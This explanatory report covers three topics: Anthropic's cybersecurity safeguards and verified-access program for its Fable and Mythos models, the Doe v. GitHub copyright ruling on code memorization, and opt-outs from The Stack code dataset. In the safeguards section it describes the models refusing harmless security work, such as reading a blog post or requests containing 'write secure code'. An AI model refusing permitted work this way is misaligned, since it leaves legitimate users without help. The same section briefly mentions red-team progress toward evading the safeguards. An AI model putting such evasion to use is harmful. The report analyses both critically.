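| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Exploits, authorized attacks to test a system | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, block a large share |
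| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, repairing known flaws | Allow |

The line between the middle categories depends on what other companies' models can do. A block may keep attackers from learning of a flaw that only Fable can find. If many public models can find a flaw, attackers can find it too, and a block mainly delays the repair. Anthropic must keep redrawing the line as other models improve.

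Since September, any user has been able to have Fable search source code for flaws, but Fable still refuses to search compiled programs. Anthropic justifies the refusal by saying that attackers search compiled programs more often than defenders do. The rule is sensible as a rough guide, because a program's developers normally have its source code and outsiders often don't. But it works poorly for a hospital that wants to check a medical device whose manufacturer keeps the source code secret.

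### Two flaws in PHP

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.1 to audit public source code like PHP's, but writing an exploit to confirm that a flaw is real would require verified access.

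The news leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would act before the repairs were made. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks (SC Media UK, October 2026, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*).

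The case is strong evidence that defenders benefit from models that can find flaws, since the audits led to repairs in software that most websites depend on. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of limits on exploits, because some attackers had working exploits within five days and nobody knows whether the limits delayed others.

A patch also shows attackers where to look for the flaw it fixes. In one test in Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5.1 received a vulnerable version of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and the patch that fixed it. With its safeguards off, the model built a complete exploit in 222 of 410 runs. Limits on writing exploits are therefore especially valuable in the days after a patch appears, when many sites have not installed it.

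### Published error rates

A classifier can mistakenly allow a harmful request or block a harmless one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports encouraging results on harmful requests. In an outside partner's test, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits or avoiding detection. These were single requests, though, and long agent tasks are harder to police. Outside testers had found no general way past the safeguards on such tasks, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief first test. Anthropic thinks complete prevention is probably impossible and aims to make evasion slow and costly.

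On the second kind, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US took this as a false-alarm rate of roughly 5%, but the figure also includes correct blocks, so the share of sessions with a false alarm can be no higher than the reported figure.

The 5% also counts sessions, not requests. As Heloir Yan points out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an agent's session can include hundreds of steps. If each step had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a chat with five steps would have about a 0.5% chance of at least one. For an agent's run of 300 steps, the chance would be

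1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

Security professionals reported far more trouble than the average false-alarm rate suggests. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM said that Fable 5 rejected even harmless tasks, such as reading a blog post, if they had any connection to security. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, said that the words "write secure code" were enough to trigger the safeguards. These are individual complaints from the days around the launch, and they are compatible with a low average. For example, if 2% of harmless requests concerned security, and 1% of all harmless requests triggered a false alarm, all of them about security, then half of the harmless security requests would be blocked.

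Suiche's example is worrying for ordinary programmers too. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, one general sentence asking for good security practice made generated code much safer. If such a sentence sends the task to a weaker model, programmers have a reason to leave it out.

The classifier Anthropic added before Fable 5's return in July blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic expected Fable 5.1 to produce significantly fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though still more than Opus 5.

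### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when malicious requests are rare. Suppose 100 of a million requests are malicious. A classifier that blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 1% of the harmless ones would block 99 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

- It blocks 99 of the 100 malicious requests.
- It also blocks 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 harmless requests.

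Of the 10,098 blocked requests, only 99 are malicious, or about 1 in 102. In general, if a share p of requests is malicious, and the classifier blocks a share c of the malicious requests and a share f of the harmless ones, the share of blocks that are correct is

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

When p is tiny, f matters most. The next table keeps the other assumptions and changes only the false-alarm rate.

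| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | Malicious blocks | False alarms | Share of blocks that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 99 | about 1,000 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 99 | about 100 | 50% |

Catching the last malicious request would add one correct block, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would avoid blocking about 9,000 harmless requests. But Anthropic deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", because a stricter threshold also catches more attacks that look almost harmless. The thousands of extra false alarms are justified only if the few additional attacks it catches would do great damage.

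By the same arithmetic, a single alarm is a bad reason to ban someone. Routing the request to a weaker model is much better, because the typical flagged user loses little.

Better rules can reduce false alarms without a new trade-off. Fable 5's biology safeguards at first covered most questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote the rules with advice from experts and specified in detail which harmless uses to allow. Anthropic reports that this substantially reduced false alarms. Harmless and harmful requests may be harder to separate this way in cybersecurity, because they can contain the same words.

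### Checking the person instead of the request

Verified access provides some of the context missing from the text of a request. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
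| Red Team | Authorized attacks, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Attacks that test power grids or bank transfers | Organizations | 25 | None |

Individuals show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An in-house team that applies for the Red Team tier must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. It must also provide evidence of its skills, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. No tier permits extortion, attacks that overload a service, or physical damage.

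The program checks its members' identities, but it can't confirm for every request that they have permission to attack the target. An approved tester could misuse the access, or someone could steal the tester's account. Anthropic therefore requires stronger login security and normally keeps records of what members do.

Anthropic reserves Mythos for vetted users and loosens the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for them. OpenAI has a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber. It limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on 30 April 2026, according to AppSec Santa (2026). According to a TechCrunch headline quoted there, OpenAI had earlier mocked Anthropic for limiting Mythos. In Anthropic's results, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on one hacking test and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, but the two scores come from different tasks, so they don't show which model is better.

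Verification can be quick. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa was blocked by Claude in the morning and approved by Anthropic that afternoon. This was soon after the program began, and a small firm that wants the Red Team tier now faces more paperwork and a longer wait.

### A head start for chosen defenders

The best argument for restriction is that it can help even if it is temporary. Once a maintainer repairs a flaw and users install the repair, it stays fixed, even if every attacker has an equally strong model a year later. Epoch AI's estimate of seven months is a rough guide to how long the defenders' head start could be. The argument is convincing for Mythos Preview because its largest improvement was in writing exploits, a skill few people had, and because its first users maintained software that billions of people rely on.

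But a head start helps only the defenders who get it. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. In *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Forrester expects a wider gap between organizations with approval and money and those without. Money matters less than it did in April, because the price of Mythos has since fallen by about two-thirds.

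Approval remains a private decision by Anthropic, which can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. Anthropic considers the laws of the country where an applicant works, and is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These concerns are reasonable, but the published process gives rejected applicants no independent body to appeal to, so they can only apply again. The US government takes part in reviews for the Specialized tier, so a foreign company that tests power grids depends on a government that does not answer to it. The June order showed how suddenly that dependence can matter. Anthropic itself called for a lasting, transparent process and for regulation that applies equally to all leading developers.

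Products that return only a model's results let more people benefit from the model without giving them direct access to it. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code. Customers receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, and a person must approve each repair, but they cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits to organizations that secure open-source software. Results-only products are a good compromise for routine scanning, but they help less with an unusual problem that none of them covers.

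Open-weight models limit how long any of these restrictions can work. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own computers, where the developer cannot check the user's identity or route a request elsewhere. The best ones are some months behind the leading closed models. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*, Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 at the earliest) and might release them without safeguards.

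Once attackers can download a model that writes exploits as well as Mythos does, blocking Fable's users will protect few people and slow down many defenders. Anthropic already allows Fable to find many of the flaws that other public models can find. By the same reasoning, it should relax its limits on exploits as open-weight models catch up, and keep the strictest limits for abilities that only its own models have.

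## Doe v. GitHub and the copyright in public code

Code generators were trained largely on code that developers had published for others to reuse. Most of those developers set conditions for doing so, and in 2022 a group of them sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot. On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of one of their main claims. The court did not decide whether training a model on public code is legal.

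Judge Eric Miller explains in the court's opinion, *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (Miller, 2026), that credit is one of the most common conditions in open-source licenses. Anyone who copies or adapts the code must include the license, with the author's name and copyright notice. According to the complaint, the companies trained Copilot on all available public GitHub repositories, and it sometimes returned passages almost word for word without any of that information.

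The missing credit also affects the people who use the code. Suppose a developer at the web shop asks for a function that groups deliveries by postcode, and accepts forty lines that match somebody's library. The shop may now be breaking a license that nobody there has seen. If the library's author later fixes a security flaw in those lines, the shop has no reason to look for the fix.

### How a model comes to repeat its training data

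A language model doesn't keep a copy of its training files to look things up in. But training can fit one passage so closely that the model assigns a high probability to each of its tokens in turn. The chance of repeating the whole passage is the product of those probabilities. For a passage of 50 tokens, if every token has the same probability, the results are:

| Probability of each correct token | Chance of repeating all 50 |
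|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 95% |

Repetition is the best-documented cause of such high probabilities. If developers have pasted a helper function into thousands of repositories, the model trains on it thousands of times. Rare wording can have a similar effect, because an odd function name that occurs in only one project has only one continuation in the training data. A long prompt that matches the original code also raises the probability, since fewer other files contain the same text.

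Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) measured these effects in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They gave a model the beginning of a passage from its training data, always took the most probable next token, and checked whether the next 50 tokens matched the original exactly. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, reproduced 33% of the test passages when prompted with 50 tokens and 65% when prompted with 450. They had deliberately chosen many passages that appeared more than once in the training data. They estimated that the model had memorized at least 1% of the training data as a whole.

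Copying is much rarer in ordinary use, where programmers seldom type the opening of someone else's file. In 2021, Albert Ziegler of GitHub examined 453,780 Python suggestions that Copilot had made to the company's staff. After setting aside trivial matches, he found 41 cases of copying, about one in 11,000 suggestions. Most came at the start of a nearly empty file, and all the copied passages appeared in at least ten public files.

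Later figures are higher, partly because the researchers counted differently. *LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models and found that even for the best ones, between 0.88% and 2.01% of the code was strikingly similar to existing open-source code. Most of the models also failed to give the right license for it. According to GitHub's documentation, less than 1% of Copilot's suggestions match public code. The newest models could do better or worse, because larger models memorize more of their training data, but developers can reduce memorization by removing duplicates before training.

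### GitHub's filter and its links to sources

GitHub lets Copilot users choose what happens when a suggestion matches public code. If they block matches, Copilot compares the suggestion and about 150 characters of the code around it with public code on GitHub. It hides the suggestion if it finds a match or a near match. If they allow matches, a feature called code referencing lists the repositories where the code appears, along with any license it finds there.

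Both settings rely on an index of public GitHub repositories that the company refreshes every few months, so they can't find code published only on another site or code that disappeared from GitHub before the last refresh. They also compare text, so they can miss a passage with renamed variables and a few reordered lines.

Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, ran into this limit in October 2022. With the filter on, Copilot produced large parts of his sparse matrix code without his name or license. Alex Graveley, who had led Copilot's development, replied that the code was similar but not the same. If so, the filter may have worked as designed.

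If somebody had copied Davis's code into another repository and deleted the license, code referencing could link to that copy, and a careful user would credit the wrong person. The user also has to open the links and follow the license, which people are less likely to do when an agent produces several hundred lines at once than when they accept one suggestion at a time.

### What the programmers had to prove

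The programmers sued under 17 U.S.C. § 1202(b), part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, rather than for ordinary copyright infringement. This section protects copyright management information, which includes a work's title, author, owner and terms of use (Sookman, 2024). It forbids intentionally removing or altering this information, and distributing copies of a work knowing that somebody removed the information without permission. In each case, the person must also know, or have reason to know, that this will help or hide an infringement.

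Section 1202 likely appeals to plaintiffs for two reasons. US authors generally have to register a work before they can sue for infringement, and few open-source developers do, but a Section 1202 claim doesn't require registration. The section also carries damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, so a million violations would cost at least $2.5 billion.

The trial judge, Jon Tigar, dismissed the claim because the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their work. On 27 September 2024 he allowed an early appeal on whether the law requires identical copies, as Sinatra (2024) describes in *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*.

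### The Ninth Circuit's opinion

The appeals court first had to decide whether the programmers could sue. Federal courts hear cases only from people who have suffered an injury or face a real risk of one, a requirement called standing. At the hearing in February 2026, Miller told the programmers' lawyer that the programmers would need to show a "nonspeculative, realistic possibility" of uncredited copying, Courthouse News reported.

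The court concluded that the programmers had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. Their complaint gave examples of Copilot reproducing the named programmers' code "essentially verbatim" and alleged that such copying increases as models grow. This part of the ruling favors future plaintiffs, who may be able to sue before they find that a model has reproduced their code for someone else. The ruling is not evidence of how often Copilot copies code, because a court at this stage assumes that the facts in the complaint are true.

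The claim then failed because, on the court's reading, Copilot and Codex do not "remove or alter" the information. Miller wrote that they create "new works that never contained that information". On this reading, Copilot is like a tailor who sews a coat similar to a designer's but leaves out the label, rather than a shop that cuts the label out of the designer's coat. It produces code one token at a time, without anyone removing a notice from an existing copy.

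The appeals court's reason differed from Tigar's. He had compared the two texts, while the appeals court asked whether anyone had removed a notice from a copy. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), a comment by a technology industry group that supported the companies, acknowledges that close similarity can be circumstantial evidence of removal. A programmer with better facts about how a notice disappeared could therefore still win.

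The court's description suits loosely similar code better than word-for-word copies. If Copilot returns forty lines that match a library exactly, few programmers would call the result a new work, and a court can treat it as a copy under ordinary copyright law, however the machine produced it. The court ruled only that the missing credit does not by itself violate section 1202, so such output can still lead to an infringement suit.

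The programmers' second theory was about training. Their lawyer, Jesse Panuccio, told the judges that the companies had copied the code, stripped the notices from it and trained the programs to ignore or remove them. This theory fits the law's wording much better, because deleting a license from a file before training removes a notice from an existing copy.

But the court declined to consider the theory, holding that the programmers had forfeited it by not raising it properly. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* explains that they had not made clear enough that they wanted to pursue it. Whether an AI company may delete license notices from its training data is therefore still an open question in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and most of the large AI companies.

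Other plaintiffs are making related claims. In December 2025, according to Sookman, a New York judge ruled in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* that claims that OpenAI intentionally removed copyright information can survive an early motion to dismiss. A California judge dismissed an artist's similar suit against Meta over training data but let the artist try again (Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*).

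One day after the Copilot ruling appeared, Anthropic cited it in a case that music publishers had brought over song lyrics, as PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports.

### The contract claims that remain

The appeal covered only the DMCA claim. Two breach-of-contract claims remain before the trial court, one over the open-source licenses and the other over selling the licensed code. They survived Tigar's 2024 ruling, which LWN covered in *Judge dismisses majority of GitHub Copilot copyright claims* (2024).

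The license claim is closer to the programmers' complaint. If a license requires a notice, copying the code without the notice breaches the license, whether or not anyone "removed" it. The companies can reply that Copilot's output is not a copy in the license's sense, or that federal copyright law overrides this kind of contract claim. Damages are also hard to calculate for code that its author gave away. An order to provide credit might matter more to the programmers than money, but it would require a reliable way to trace output to its source, and GitHub's present tools can't do that for altered code.

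### Credit for authors or a "super-copyright"

The best argument for the programmers begins with their offer to let anyone use their code, including companies that sell it, as long as their names and terms stayed with it. If a person had copied the same forty lines and deleted the notice, section 1202 could apply. A company that does this through a model produces the same result many times over, but under the ruling it avoids liability because the deletion happened where no one could see it, or because the notice never appeared in the output.

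Opponents said the programmers wanted the courts to invent a right to credit that Congress never granted. That objection is weak for verbatim copies, where the programmers ask only that an existing notice stay attached, but stronger for code that merely resembles theirs.

Microsoft and GitHub argued that covering works that only resemble a protected one would have "staggering" results, according to Mealey's *Microsoft, GitHub Respond To Coders' AI Appeal; Amici Warn Of 'Super-Copyright'* (2025). Outside groups warned of a "super-copyright". Authors Alliance (2025), which represents authors who want their work to be widely read, argued that people who adapt a work have never had to add the original's copyright information, and that requiring it would encourage frivolous suits.

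The digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) filed a joint brief with Public Knowledge (EFF, 2025). In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) called the ruling a win for internet users and programmers. EFF's concern applies to programming because people constantly write code that resembles other code. There are a limited number of sensible ways to check an e-mail address, and a developer who independently writes such a check shouldn't face a $2,500 claim for failing to credit someone else who wrote similar code.

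Bersh (2026), in the *Stanford Law Review*, proposes a rule between these positions. AI companies would be liable under section 1202 only for output that exactly matches training data, where the loss of the notice is clear and the company could have avoided it. GitHub's filter, which already finds many exact matches before a suggestion appears, supports the claim that companies could avoid the loss. The rule would usually spare the independent e-mail checker but still cover the forty copied lines. However, a company could escape liability by having its model rename a variable.

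### Whether training is fair use

The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether training on public code is fair use, the rule in US law that allows some copying without permission. In fair use cases, courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the user took and the effect on the market for the original. CCIA's comment on the opinion appeared under a headline that overstates the result by saying the Ninth Circuit "saves AI Training".

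On 29 September 2026, thirteen days after the Copilot opinion, another appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled against Ross Intelligence, a defunct startup. Ross had built a legal search tool with material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the decision the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

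| Case | Material copied | Position on fair use |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | Legal headnotes | Not fair use, upheld on appeal |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Books | Training was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated books was not; settled |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Books | Fair use on the evidence presented |
| Concord v. Anthropic | Song lyrics | Undecided as of 17 October 2026 |

Two trial judges in the same California district issued the rulings on books, and they reasoned differently. According to a July 2026 scorecard by law professor Jorge Contreras (Contreras, 2026), the judge in the Meta case thought training a language model would usually not be fair use, but ruled for Meta because the authors had argued their case poorly. The authors have asked for permission to appeal, citing the split (Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*). Contreras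 listed no such appeal as of 30 July.

The Ross ruling is a poor guide to Copilot. The Third Circuit stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes, though copyright lawyers expect other parties to test the court's reasoning soon. Ross was also building a rival to the service whose headnotes it used. And the ruling may change, because Ross has said it will ask the full court to rehear the case (PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026)).

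Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect an expression if the idea behind it can be expressed in only a few ways. This matters more for code than for books, because much short, routine code can be written in only a few ways. If other courts follow the Third Circuit and apply merger narrowly, owners could claim protection for more of their code.

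In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court held that it was fair use for Google to copy about 11,500 lines from Java so that programmers could use familiar commands on a new platform. Those lines mainly named and organized functions, and Google wrote its own code to carry them out. A model's developer copies the working code as well, and copies all of it. But the developer can argue that the model is for writing new programs, and that most of its output resembles no single source.

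Market harm is unusual for free code, because no one loses a sale when a developer generates a function instead of downloading a library. The library's author may still lose users, credit and volunteers who would have reported bugs. It is unclear how much weight a court would give these losses. Nguyen and Porter, two legal scholars, agree with the plaintiffs in AI class actions that training is unlawful copying, based on Ninth Circuit decisions from the 1990s on copying by new technologies. Until an appeals court hears a case about a language model trained on code, both sides have respectable arguments, and developers who object can do little except use the opt-outs that some collections offer.

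### Rewriting a program without copying its text

All of these disputes depend on the premise that somebody copied text. Copyright protects how a program is written but not what it does, so anyone may write a new program with the same function. In practice, this used to take enough work to protect most projects, but coding agents have made it much easier.

The Python library chardet, which guesses the character encoding of a text file, became a test case in March 2026. Mark Pilgrim originally published it under the LGPL, which requires modified versions to stay under the same terms. Dan Blanchard, who had maintained chardet for more than a decade, used Claude to rewrite it and released the result as version 7.0 under the MIT license, which requires little more than a copyright notice. Simon Willison followed the dispute in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation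 of code?* (2026).

Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to change the license. He argued that they knew the old code well, so this was not a clean-room rewrite. In a clean-room rewrite, one group studies the original and describes what it does, and a second group that has never seen the original writes new code from the description. Blanchard replied that he had started from an empty repository and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL code. He also ran a plagiarism detector, which found at most 1.29% similarity between the new files and those of earlier versions.

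Pilgrim is right that there was no clean room, since Blanchard had years of exposure to the old code and Claude had probably seen it in training. But the law doesn't require a clean room, which is a way of proving that nobody copied. The deciding issue is whether the new code contains protected expression from the old. The plagiarism detector's similarity score of 1.29% is good evidence that neither Blanchard nor Claude copied the text. It is weaker evidence about structure, such as how the library divides its work into stages. Copyright can also protect structure, and a plagiarism detector may miss similarities in it.

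US copyright requires a human author, so the parts that Claude wrote may have no copyright. If so, nobody could enforce even the new MIT license's requirement to give credit for them. Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, describes people on social media who threaten to copy AI-made work on these grounds. Because of this risk, software companies document what their engineers contributed and rely more on trade secrets, according to Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection*.

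Hobbyists are taking a greater legal risk by using AI to decompile video games, which means rebuilding readable source code from the finished program. Volunteer teams used to need years for one game. On 15 October 2026, the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work, as 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (October 2026).

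Unlike Blanchard, these hobbyists work directly from the original. Many aim for source code that compiles into exactly the same program, and copyright also covers a program's compiled form. The new source is closer to a translation than to an independent rewrite, even if it contains none of the studio's variable names or comments. US courts have sometimes accepted decompilation as fair use when a company needed it to make its own product compatible, but that is a weak defense for publishing a whole game.

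TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) explains that agents are so good at decompilation because a program can compare each attempt with the original, which lets the agent keep trying without anyone reading its code. When an open-source project publishes thorough tests, an agent can similarly keep revising a rewrite until it passes them all. The best-tested libraries may therefore be the easiest to reproduce under a different license.

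## The Stack, opt-outs and disclosure of training code

The Ninth Circuit left open whether companies may train models on public code. The Stack, a public collection of source code for training code generators, is an attempt to give authors a say without waiting for the courts. BigCode, a research project led by the AI company Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, released the first version in October 2022. A 2025 survey, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, calls it the most influential resource for training code models. Nvidia and JetBrains have trained models on it, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*.

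Hugging Face built the third version without BigCode. The sizes below come from Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* and its companion page for the training set.

| Version | Newest code | Full collection | Training set | Files with no license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 (2022) | 2022 | 6.4 TB | 200 billion tokens | Left out |
| v2 (2024) | 2023 | 67.5 TB | 550 billion tokens | Included |
| v3 (2026) | August 2025 | 113.7 TB | 4.9 trillion tokens | Included |

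### Selecting files by license

For v1, BigCode kept only files under permissive licenses, such as MIT, which set few conditions. It left out files with no license and those under copyleft licenses, such as the GPL, which require modified versions to keep the same terms. Kocetkov, Li and colleagues report in *The Stack* (2022) that they downloaded 137 million GitHub repositories and found no license in about 82% of them. In 30 popular languages, only 3.1 TB of the 29.6 TB of files was permissively licensed.

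Since v2, the collection has also included files with no license, although their authors have given nobody permission to reuse them. Oddly, it still excludes copyleft code, whose authors do allow reuse on certain conditions. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* that they were unsure how the copyleft community felt about training and that there was relatively little such code.

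The best defense of including unlicensed code is that many people who publish code without a license mean to share it and never think about adding one. That is probably true of a lot of student exercises, but software cannot identify which owners meant to share their code. In *Legal issue(s)*, valknight, the owner of an unlicensed website, objected that the project had copied the site illegally. The reply pointed to the opt-out form.

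Software assigns the license labels in The Stack by scanning files with names like LICENSE or README and applying any license it finds to everything in the same folder and below. If a developer pastes a GPL function into an MIT project, the function gets the wrong label. Kocetkov and colleagues also misclassified three copyleft licenses as permissive at first and had to remove the affected files later.

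Even when code has the correct license label, crediting its source remains a problem. Hughes, de Vries and colleagues (2023), in *The BigCode Project Governance Card*, write that BigCode kept only licenses without an attribution clause, because a model cannot reliably credit its sources. This description of the licenses cannot be right, because MIT, the most common license in the data, requires a copyright notice. The dataset's terms also require users to honor attribution clauses.

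BigCode offers a tool that searches the training data for a piece of generated code and shows where it came from. This is better than GitHub's code referencing in one respect, because it searches the data the model was trained on instead of a separate index, but it still depends on users choosing to check.

### Removing duplicates and personal data

Developers often copy each other's files. Kocetkov and colleagues found 51.76 billion files but only 5.28 billion distinct ones, so each distinct file appeared about ten times on average. It is easy to store identical files only once, but harder to find near-duplicates, such as two copies with different comments.

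The software for v2 and v3 breaks each file into overlapping sequences of five tokens. The similarity of files A and B is

J(A, B) = (sequences in both files) / (sequences in at least one file).

If two files have 100 distinct sequences each and share 85, their Jaccard similarity is 85/115, or about 0.74. This is above the 0.7 threshold, so they count as near-duplicates.

There are too many pairs among hundreds of millions of files to compare them all, so the software uses a shortcut called MinHash. It puts all possible sequences in a random order and records which of each file's sequences comes first. Two files' records match only if the first sequence across both files is one they share. Every sequence in the two files is equally likely to come first, so the chance of a match is exactly J. The software repeats this with 256 random orders, and the two files in the example would match on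 about 189 of them. It then groups files whose records partly match and compares only those.

Removing near-duplicates from training code reduces memorization and makes models better. With 100 attempts per problem, a small model trained on permissively licensed Python solved 27.2% of the test problems when near-duplicates were left in the training data and 37.0% when they were removed.

To remove personal data, BigCode paid 1,399 crowd workers to mark names, e-mail addresses, passwords and similar items in 12,000 code samples. It then trained a detector on these labels and used it to replace such items with placeholders. The detector scored 90% on a measure that combines missed items and false alarms, so some real passwords get through. Hugging Face applies this step only to the training set of v3 and warns that the full collection may contain working credentials. Anyone who has published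 a password on GitHub should change it.

### How an author withdraws code

A programmer can enter a GitHub username in the search tool "Am I in The Stack?", which lists the matching repositories. To withdraw some or all of them, the programmer files a request on GitHub, so that BigCode can check that the account owns the repositories. According to BigCode's *Datasets*, the next version and later ones then exclude the code.

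| Model in training | Withdrawals by then |
|---|---|
| SantaCoder (2022) | 9 people with 299 repositories, 138 of them in the dataset |
| StarCoder (2023) | 44 people |
| StarCoder2 (2024) | 91 users and organizations, 1,561 repositories |

The first row comes from *SantaCoder* (2023). For StarCoder2, withdrawals removed 22,066 files, fewer than one in 20,000. Requests have become more common since then, and Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / bigcode-project issue stats* shows 1,664 entries in the project's current opt-out repository.

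Such small numbers are weak evidence that authors agree. BigCode announced the StarCoder2 training run on X, where most of the affected developers probably never saw it. It also consulted 50 people in interviews and workshops. None of those interviewed wanted to withdraw, though they valued knowing and having the choice. However, people who attend a workshop on data rights are not typical. Those who did withdraw said, among other things, that BigCode should have asked first, that using their code without payment was unfair, or that their code was too poor to learn from.

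Only the person or organization whose account owns a repository can withdraw it from The Stack, so most contributors to large projects cannot withdraw the code they wrote. In a forum thread titled *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a contributor to the NixOS operating system objected to the use of their work but could not act for the organization. Others replied that the project's MIT license already permits any use, and one welcomed training because it would make models better at Nix. Letting each contributor withdraw separately would be hard because many people may have edited the same file.

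Copies are a bigger gap, because withdrawing an author's code doesn't remove a function that somebody has already pasted into another repository, as *StarCoder* (2023) acknowledges. Removing duplicates can make this worse. The v3 training set keeps one file from each group of near-duplicates, choosing the one from the repository with the most stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), and that repository may well belong to someone other than the author.

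The full v3 collection labels groups of near-copies, so Hugging Face could find most near-copies of a withdrawn file automatically. It would then need to identify the file's original author, because otherwise someone who had only copied a popular library could have every copy withdrawn.

### Models that have already trained

Withdrawing code from the dataset does not affect models already trained on that code. Hughes and colleagues call removing specific information from a trained model an open technical problem. Retraining without the code is sure to work, but training StarCoder's base model took about 320,000 GPU hours, and no company will repeat that for one repository.

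Old versions of the dataset also stay in use. In another complaint titled *Legal issue(s)*, the user arborelia reported that the search tool showed their code as removed from v2.1, while Hugging Face still distributed v2.0.1, the version used to train StarCoder2. Users promise to update their copies, but they had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by May 2023, and checking all those copies is impractical.

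BigCode planned to update the dataset every three months, but according to its *Dataset Card for The Stack*, v1.2 covers opt-out requests up to 9 February 2023 and the next version, v1.3, covers those up to 29 July 2026. In the meantime, new models kept using the old data. The report on *EngGPT2* (2026), a language model, describes training on a code collection that reflects withdrawals only up to February 2023, so a withdrawal in 2024 would have had no effect on the model.

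### Software Heritage's conditions

BigCode took the code for v2 from Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive that tries to preserve all public source code. Software Heritage (2023) had set three conditions for training on its archive:

- The developer must release the resulting model under a suitable open license, with its documentation and tools.
- The developer must identify the training data precisely, for example by publishing an identifier for each file.
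- Where possible, authors must be able to exclude their code before training begins.

The archive could enforce this to some extent. The v2 dataset contained only identifiers, and according to BigCode's *The Stack v2*, bulk access to the files required an agreement with Software Heritage and the French research institute Inria. Software Heritage called StarCoder2 "fully aligned" with its conditions. That description fits the first two conditions, since BigCode released the model and the identifiers, but it overstates compliance with the third because few authors knew they could object.

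Later users may have been less careful. In a May 2026 talk, the archive's director, Di Cosmo (2026), told his audience that they were all using v2 and asked who was respecting the principles and who was contributing back.

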